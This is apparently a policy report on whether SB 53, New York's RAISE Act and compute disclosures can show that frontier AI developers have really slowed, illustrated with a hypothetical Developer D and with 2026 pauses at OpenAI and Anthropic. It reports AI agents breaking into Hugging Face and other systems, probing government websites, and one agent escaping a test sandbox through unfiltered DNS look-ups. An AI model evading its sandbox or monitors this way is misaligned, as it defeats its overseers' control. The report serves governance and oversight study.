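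This duty is the most promising one in SB 53 for judging pace, because it covers how a company uses its models internally, whether or not it releases them. The wording weakens it in several places, starting with "any assessment", since a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The lawyers Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that if reporting depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, companies have a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously.

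Each large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and it must follow that framework. A developer that has promised quarterly assessments therefore cannot simply stop doing them, but it writes the framework itself and could promise less.

The definition of catastrophic risk also narrows what an assessment has to cover. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Speeding up AI research isn't on this list, so an honest assessment could leave it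 out, though a developer might discuss it as something that could lead to a loss of control.

The law does not require the summary to include any quantities. A developer need not name its models or report how much computing they use for research, how much of its code they write, or how many people use them. It could write: "We assessed the catastrophic risk from internal use of our frontier models this quarter and judged it to be low." That sentence could be true whether the company's research had halved or doubled.

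### Incident and whistleblower reports

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must instead tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
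- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena point out that every category except deception requires actual harm. They thought it unclear whether even the deception category covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in the summer of 2026. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Cal OES's deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

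Under the EU's Code, if an unreleased model breaks into another company's computers, the incident should lead to a report that identifies the model. California's report form has fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. The last field could alert officials that a company had a powerful unreleased model, but they would seldom receive the form under the current definition of a qualifying event.

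Developers also cannot report what they have not noticed. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

The whistleblower rules could lead to more disclosure. A developer may not prevent a "covered employee" from making certain disclosures to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, or punish the employee for making them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

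A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The definition leaves out the engineers who schedule jobs on the chips and the researchers who run the experiments, who are probably the best witnesses to hidden research. They still have some protection, because SB 53 preserves an older section of California's labour code under which other employees can report violations of the law. But the new internal channel and the compulsory notice of rights are for covered employees.

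### Who else sees the confidential reports

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and covered employees' reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which normally gives anyone a right to request state documents. So neither a rival nor a journalist could obtain them by filing a request.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both reports go to the legislature and the governor, and both must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law requires no such report on internal-use summaries, so the public will not even learn how many Cal OES received.

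The summaries are also harder to share within government. Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law does not give this permission for the internal-use summaries, and it requires Cal OES to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The federal officials best able to interpret a summary might therefore never see it. Arnold and Llerena criticise this kind of restriction because assessments of internal use are among the most likely places to find surprising developments in AI research.

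### Whether a false claim to have slowed would be illegal

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Neither rule applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

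The ban does not mention pace, so whether it covers a false claim to have slowed depends on how the company words the claim. It probably would not cover a statement that the company was slowing down only to concentrate on its existing products, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. If the company said it had halved its research to lower the chance of losing control of its models, it would be describing how it manages a catastrophic risk. If it cited a commitment in its framework, it would also be making a statement about compliance. Companies that slow for safety reasons will normally want to say so, which brings their claims within the law's scope.

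The ban is harder to apply when a claim is true but incomplete. A company might announce, "To manage catastrophic risk, we have postponed our next large training run", after postponing the run and moving all of its chips to other research. Because the ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, the Attorney General could argue that the company had created a false impression of restraint. The company would answer that it did postpone the run and never mentioned its other research, and a court would have to decide. The company would still face more legal risk than under BIS's proposed rule, where it could safely have sent a truthful affirmation.

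The penalties are small. Only the Attorney General can sue, and a court can impose at most $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. According to the Assembly's analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones that broke the same rules would not face this fine. A rival that slowed because it believed a false announcement could not sue under the law.

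For a company with billions in revenue, the investigation would do more harm than the fine. A public lawsuit over a false safety claim, with lawyers reading internal messages about how the company used its chips, could drive away customers and staff. The ban therefore makes an announcement more credible, but how much depends on whether the company expects anyone to investigate.

### Compliance in 2026

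Little is known about how companies have complied, partly because half of the documents are confidential. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She also said that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for an incident report. Cal OES accepts the quarterly summaries through a portal but has no duty to publish how many companies use it.

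The best-known alleged violation concerns OpenAI's published framework. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), an article on a little-known website, argued in February that OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as high-risk under the framework and then released it while maintaining that the relevant part did not apply. OpenAI disputed that reading. Whoever was right, the dispute shows a weakness of holding companies to rules they wrote themselves, because an ambiguous sentence gives the company a defence. A company that had made a vague promise to slow could use the same defence.

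Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach, according to Mission Local. SB 53 provides for no routine inspections. An earlier version of the bill, preserved on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) page, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September Newsom ordered his officials to recommend changes within two months. He asked them to consider placing independent verifiers inside the labs, having such verifiers check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more cases of loss of control.

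*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarised the officials' recommendations on 18 November, and these went further. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and companies would have to be transparent about their use of AI to automate AI research.

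These changes would supply most of the evidence of pace that SB 53 lacks. A verifier present during training would know when a run started, and a cap on self-improvement would be hard to enforce without measuring how much research AI was doing. But the changes are only recommendations, and the year's legislative session had ended with the governor's signing deadline on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would start to apply in 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators agreed to treat it as urgent (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

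Newsom signed two laws about auditors in September. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which the state will certify independent verification organisations to assess AI models for safety risks. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the California Senate's release, and state officials have until May 2027 to publish the certification criteria. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, but according to Moses it does not start until 2029 and doesn't require any developer to hire one. A company that wanted to prove it had slowed could eventually ask a certified organisation to check, but the organisation would be certified for its expertise in safety, and counting research compute is closer to accounting.

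Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treat SB 53 as a first step meant to generate evidence for later policy. They want California to strengthen its capacity to assess models, get fuller information about serious incidents, and respond to the prospect of AI that fully automates AI research. Their description of the law's purpose is fair. The drafters wanted to know about dangers and did not try to provide a way to measure how fast developers are moving.

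The federal government could still weaken SB 53. Moses writes that the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force targets California's laws, among others. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard for incident reports. But in late 2026 federal policy was moving towards more oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. It also reports that the SI Force, a White House body, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

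### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will add a second state regime. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, and the amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the laws of California and Illinois, all three built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them and report every year. All three states define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face could fall outside New York's law, as it did California's.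 The shorter deadline would reveal nothing about the pace of a developer that has no reportable incident.

### Developer D under SB 53

Suppose Developer D has several billion dollars in revenue and releases its models in California on the same days as in Europe, each with a system card. Its last release was on 15 January. Its next is on 15 October at its ordinary pace, or on 15 July of the following year in the other two situations.

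Between 15 January and 15 October, D does not have to publish a transparency report, whether it is training the new model, has halved its research, or is running dozens of hidden experiments. Its website looks the same in all three situations, so the lack of a report has a likelihood ratio of 1. A reader who put the chance of real slowing at 20% in January should still put it at 20% in early October.

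After 15 October, a rival that expected a new model about every nine months would start to doubt that D, still silent, was moving at its ordinary pace. But D never had to publish a schedule, and a model can be late because it performed badly in tests. Even a rival that ruled out ordinary pace could not tell real slowing from concealed continuation, and would put the probability of real slowing at 50%. The next system card, published 18 months after the last, would confirm the long gap but, like the EU file, would not show whether D had delayed the training or only the release.

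The confidential summaries are a little more useful. Suppose D sends Cal OES a summary of its internal-use assessments at the end of every quarter, and each summary lists the models its staff are using.

| Summary | Ordinary pace | Real slowing | Concealed continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Last model | Last model | Last model and an unreleased one |
| 30 September | Last model and the new one | Last model | Last model and an unreleased one |
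| 31 December | New model | Last model | Last model and an unreleased one |

A Cal OES official who read these three summaries could tell the situations apart by the end of the year. The June summary alone would reveal the concealed work, seven months before D's postponed run was due to start. Neither the EU notice nor BIS's affirmation could have done that.

Under California's way of counting operations, if D made its unreleased model by continuing to train its last one, which took 6 × 10^26 operations, the new version is also a frontier model, and the risks of using it fall under D's framework. D could avoid this by training a separate model from scratch with just under 10^26 operations. The law would not cover that model, but D would be doing its secret research with a model trained on less than a sixth of the computing, which would probably slow D down.

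However, the table depends on D's choice to list its models. Suppose a developer in D's position that was concealing its work would mention the unreleased model 40% of the time and otherwise write a general summary that named no models. Suppose also that a developer that had really slowed would mention a new model 5% of the time, for instance because it had finished one before slowing. An official who had already ruled out ordinary pace would start with a 50% estimate that the developer had really slowed. A summary that mentioned a new model would lower that estimate to about 11%. A summary that didn't would raise it only to about 61%, because 60% of concealing developers would also leave new models out.

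D also controls the timing of its summaries. If it had told Cal OES that it would send one each March, none would be due between its decision in early April to postpone the run and the start of the run the following February. It would be up to Cal OES to question whether that schedule is reasonable, and the office is not responsible for checking whether companies have slowed. Its staff could not tell D's rivals what they had read.

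A public announcement might therefore help D as much as either set of documents. Suppose D announces in April that it has cut its research to reduce the risk of losing control of its models. Suppose a developer that had slowed would announce this 90% of the time and, without the ban on false statements, a concealing developer would do so 80% of the time. A rival that had ruled out D working at an ordinary pace would raise its probability that D had slowed from 50% to only 53%. If the ban deterred some concealing developers and lowered the 80% to 60%, that probability would rise to 60%.

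The ban also gives D's employees a reason to speak. In California, unlike in Europe, a false claim about how D manages catastrophic risk would itself be a violation, and the law would protect an employee who reported it to the Attorney General. D would have to trust everyone who knew about the hidden research to stay silent for nine months. D could avoid most of this danger by announcing nothing, since SB 53 does not require a developer to say whether it has slowed.

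## GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and whether training compute tracks progress

These laws rely on training compute more than on any other measure of model development, and only the EU's AI Office can ask for it with any precision. But a drop in training compute may not mean that a developer has slowed. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 and was clearly more capable. If Developer D reported half as many operations for its next model as for its last, an official who concluded that D had slowed could be wrong.

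### A better model from a smaller run

OpenAI had historically used about 100 times as much compute to train each new generation of GPT as it used for the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue that trend. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025).

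Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute from the size of the cluster and the length of the run. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, drawing partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, and the run at 90 to 165 days. If the chips achieved a third of their full speed, a run of 120 days on 70,000 chips would have taken about 2.4 × 10^26 operations. The lowest figures for both would give about 1 × 10^26, and the highest almost 5 × 10^26. The estimate for GPT-5 relies more on reasoning about how OpenAI worked that year, so the direction of the change between the two models is more certain than its size.

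Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared the abilities of 179 models by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve, σ, which runs from 0 to 1:

score = σ(slope × (ability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Fitting all the scores at once puts models on the same scale even if they never took the same tests. GPT-4.5's estimated ability was 2.09, and GPT-5's, at its high reasoning setting, was 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 a year on this scale, so the gap is about a year of ordinary progress.

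The gap exaggerates how much OpenAI improved in those six months, though. The earlier o1 had already outscored GPT-4.5, at 2.28, and o3 reached 2.51 before GPT-5 came out, so GPT-5 was only 0.14 better than OpenAI's previous best. The comparison still shows that a developer can get a better model from a smaller training run.

Epoch AI explains this by a change in how OpenAI trained its models. Developers used to use about 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training, the later stages that refine a pretrained model. Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to scale up post-training, which produced "reasoning models" that work through a problem before answering. Epoch estimated, very roughly, that these methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth as much computing for pretraining. If a model had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million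 of post-training, it might now need only $20 million of pretraining with the same post-training.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but competitors were pressing it, and this would have taken more time, experiments and data than it had. Its total spending on computing for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A rival who knew only the sizes of the two training runs might have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down.

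This is only one case, but it should make a reader cautious about treating a smaller run as evidence that a developer has slowed. Suppose a developer that had slowed would report a smaller run 60% of the time, and one that had not slowed would do so 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a report of a smaller run would raise the estimated probability that the developer has slowed from 20% to 33%.

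### What the final run leaves out

Developers report the computing used in the run that produced the model, but most research computing goes to other work. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024, using press reports of documents shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on running models for its users, and $1 billion on research computing, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed the period was two years, so it counted $2 billion of research computing and $5 billion of research and development in total.

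Only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing, or a tenth, went to the final training runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

These figures are uncertain because the investor documents included projections for the last quarter of the year and Epoch had to guess the training compute of several models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 12.3% of the research computing budget at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

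Denain and Wu warn that a share of spending is not the same as a share of operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often, and developers still pay for those chips while they wait for the next run or fix a failed one. If OpenAI's experiments got half as many operations per dollar as its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of its operations. D's planned run would use a similar share, a fifth of its research compute for the year.

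Most information about 2025 and 2026 covers total computing. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

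Estimates of compute for individual training runs have not kept up with new models. In 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5, but outsiders have little evidence to test that forecast. In July 2026, an Epoch summary still listed xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

### How quickly training methods improve

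Suppose D drops its plan for a run of 2 × 10^27 operations. A year after training its last model on 6 × 10^26, it trains the next one on 3 × 10^26. If D's methods have become three times as efficient in that year, the new run has the same effect as 9 × 10^26 operations would have had with the old methods:

3 × 10^26 × 3 = 9 × 10^26, which is 1.5 times the last run

Developer D's reported compute has halved, but its new model should be better than the old one. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

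The threefold gain is only an assumption, and published estimates vary widely. The most recent comes from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI. It pools four estimates to get a gain of about 2.5 times a year. The main estimate tracks how much computing it takes to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better chips. Only the other three concern training, so the pooled figure is an imperfect guide to what D can save on a training run.

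Estimates that focus on training are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues estimated how much less training compute the best models needed each year to reach a given ability. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives its author's best guess for all training, including post-training. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing model. Catching up is easier than setting a new record, because a developer can copy methods or train on a stronger model's outputs.

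| Estimate | Efficiency gain in a year | Effect of a half-size run a year later, compared with the last run |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times (range 1.5 to 7.5) | 1.25 times (0.75 to 3.75) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 3 times (0.5 to 25) |
| Epoch AI essay | 10 times (range 2 to 50) | 5 times (1 to 25) |
| MIRI | 60 times | 30 times |

By every central estimate, D could halve its training run and still get a better model a year later. At the low end of Tadepalli's range or Ho and colleagues' range, the model would be worse. An official could not interpret D's two compute figures without knowing how much D's methods had improved, and neither the EU's documentation nor California's reports include that.

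The essay also argues that much of this gain comes from better training data, on which developers have spent billions of dollars. Some of the gain may only reflect how computing is counted when a small model is distilled from a larger one. The small model's total usually leaves out the computing used to train the larger model, as it does in the EU's count. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing.

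The EU and California both count compute used after pretraining, so moving compute from pretraining to post-training does not hide it. But the total can mislead, because an operation in one stage can improve a model far more than an operation in another. In Epoch's illustration of GPT-5's methods, better post-training cut pretraining spending by about $180 million, while post-training spending stayed at $2 million.

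### Why compute still matters over several years

D's smaller run also supports the opposing case. With methods three times as efficient, the planned run of 2 × 10^27 operations would have been equivalent to 6 × 10^27 with the old methods, ten times the last run. The smaller run is equivalent to 1.5 times the last run. D's models are still improving, but much more slowly than they would have with the planned run.

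Ho and colleagues' formula turns this into a difference in ability:

ability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with the same recipe at different sizes, and found that b rose by about 0.3 a year. D's planned run would add about 0.50 to its ability in a year, and the half-size run about 0.18. On this estimate, a developer that cut its runs in half would make a little over a third of its planned progress. These numbers are uncertain, since k differed between the three families and the yearly rise in b could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

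The strongest evidence that training compute tracks progress comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper relates the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to the models' scores on one broad benchmark, controlling for release date and developer. Training compute accounted for roughly 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models. In its data, the training compute of the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient.

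There are good reasons to discount this when judging a single developer. The data end before GPT-5 came out. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, which captures little of the newer post-training. They report 5,000-fold growth from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Meta's published details for Llama 2 give about 8 × 10^23 operations, so GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10^27. That is three times what the cluster could have performed at full speed in 165 days, even using Epoch's largest estimate of its size. Even if compute explains most of the long trend, comparing two successive models can be badly misleading, because Mertens and colleagues found that models from the same developer could differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they used compute.

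If a developer stopped scaling, its methods might also improve more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer language model designs in small experiments and found that the newer designs' advantage grew with the size of the run. According to the Epoch essay, the newer design was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These runs were tiny by frontier standards, so the pattern may not hold at 10^26. If it does, some of the apparent progress in methods depends on continuing to make runs bigger.

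Total computing has tracked OpenAI's progress better than the size of individual training runs has. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total computing grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025. Over roughly this period, the best models' yearly gain in ability rose from 0.35 to 0.69 after April 2024, according to Ho and colleagues. Their method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations where none had happened, so the exact change is doubtful, but progress clearly did not slow when the growth of training runs did.

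A developer would struggle to make up for a lasting fall in its total computing. If developer D and a rival start with equal computing, and D halves its own and keeps it there for two years while the rival triples its computing each year, D ends with an eighteenth of what the rival has. Better methods would close the gap only if D found them and the rival didn't, and methods tend to spread. Moving computing into post-training would not help for long either. Epoch wrote in September 2025 that post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up much of the training budget, and that it could not keep growing at that rate for much more than a year.

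AI that does research might weaken this argument. Tadepalli modelled a developer whose computing and human staff stay fixed while AI takes over more of the research. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. His model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which would be scarce at a developer that had cut its computing. It also holds total computing constant, whereas D would have halved its research compute.

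### How outsiders estimate compute

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, anyone can estimate the training compute with the formula in the Commission's guidelines. For closed models, researchers use whatever evidence they can find, such as the size of a data centre, the length of a run or an executive's remark about its cost. Epoch AI lists Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, at 1.6 × 10^25 operations, partly because its benchmark scores resembled those of models with known compute, and labels the figure low-precision. Such an estimate is reasonable for deciding whether a model crosses a legal threshold, but it can't be used to test whether compute tracks ability, because it was partly derived by assuming that it does.

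Outsiders can estimate a developer's total computing more reliably. OpenAI disclosed that it used about 0.6 gigawatts of power for computing at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into a number of chips, using Nvidia's sales to estimate which chips OpenAI had and how much power each needed. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gave 1.64 million.

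The two methods agreed less well for 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000 chips. For Anthropic, Epoch relied mainly on a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch allowed a wider margin of error because OpenAI might be biased.

Estimates this precise would probably reveal that a developer had halved all its computing, but they might miss one that halved only its research computing. If D, like OpenAI in 2025, used half its chips to serve customers, halving its research computing would lower its total by a quarter. The low end of Epoch's range for OpenAI is 28% below the central estimate, so a fall of a quarter could be an error in the estimate. If D moved the spare chips to serving customers, its total would not change.

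### What developers publish

Developers now disclose less about their models than they did in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports results from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on these disclosures. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what companies disclose about computing. A separate Stanford HAI article describes the whole industry as opaque about training compute and notes that this has hardly changed in three years.

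Companies disclose more about their finances when they want to sell shares. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai became public this way, and Denain and Wu expected to learn more when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares. Epoch reported that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. If a company published such a total every quarter, rivals could see a large and lasting cut in its computing within months, without asking the AI Office. But the total couldn't show whether the company had cut computing for research or for serving customers.

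## The pauses of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic, set against each law

Quarterly accounts might reveal a months-long cut in computing, but the slowdowns developers announced in 2026 were much shorter. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer, and in September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, to January 2027. These cases allow the laws to be tested on real companies as well as on Developer D.

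### OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes the company's first pause. OpenAI said it slowed because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and because it had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good answers and actions. It used the time to attack and strengthen its own research environments and to extend its monitoring.

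The pause covered only the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The announcement does not mention a pause in pretraining or work on models for internal use. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* called the pause "specific".

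Some of the other changes may have slowed OpenAI more. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let each kind of work resume separately, with safety research first, and a significant number of jobs were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

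The new monitoring also uses about 20% as much compute as the models it monitors. If a fixed set of chips must do both, the monitored work gets 1/1.2 of its former compute, a cut of about 17%, for as long as the monitoring lasts. This is the second of the two ways of slowing that Larsen and Dean describe, in which a safeguard makes the inputs less productive. A report on total research compute would not show this cut, because the chips used for monitoring are still being used for research.

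The public learned of the pause only after it had happened. OpenAI gave no start or end date, but the pause lasted two weeks and was over by 18 August, so it must have begun by the 4th. OpenAI had told a news outlet first that it was slowing the release of Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three weeks later, Kahn's (2026) headline for *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* included both that acceleration and the hope of OpenAI's chief scientist that the industry would slow down. A company can pause some of its training while its research as a whole speeds up.

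### The halt in September

The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. OpenAI had asked an agent to find information inside a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. The agent failed to reach a search engine directly. But the sandbox did not fully filter DNS requests, the look-ups that turn a web address into a location on the internet, and the agent used them to contact a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

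OpenAI then stopped training its latest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the public API kept running, so customers could not have noticed a difference. The company decided not to restart the training run in which the escape occurred and planned a new one with more measures against such behaviour. If that meant discarding weeks of training, it could have delayed OpenAI more than the halt did.

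OpenAI announced the halt on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision to halt came after that disclosure. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave a different chronology, summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), in which the halt ran from 20 September to 1 October. The halt lasted six days counted from the public announcement, or eleven counted from the escape. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the halt was in effect for the first five of those eleven days.

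OpenAI told reporters in September that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. Short stops are also becoming routine. Fortune (2026) reported that under the August procedures, staff must pause a training run if they receive an alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. By November, the monitoring system automatically paused a job if a research model reached the internet, and a central control system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI is unlikely to announce every stop, so a rival that counted only the announced ones would have a poor record of how often OpenAI was training.

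On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A regulator that received this documentation each time would have a dated record of when a run was about to resume, which none of the three laws provides.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

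Anthropic had taken a different position on 14 August, when it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, it still moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, froze the settings of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. It is unclear how much training counted as non-essential.

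On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced the larger step, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model. The delay was mainly to gain time to secure the company's model weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Other research and development continued.

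Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can presumably use the model for safety work immediately. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and it will also have to judge whether research that serves both purposes, such as a better way of detecting a model's mistakes, counts as safety or capabilities.

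Amodei offered the wait as a small step towards a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Why six weeks might amount to three days

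The forecasting model behind Lifland's median of two to three days simulates how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Running it with and without a measure gives two arrival dates for each milestone, and the estimate is the gap between them. Lifland applied the same model to waiting periods, with these median results:

| Waiting period before using a new model for AI research | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
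|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

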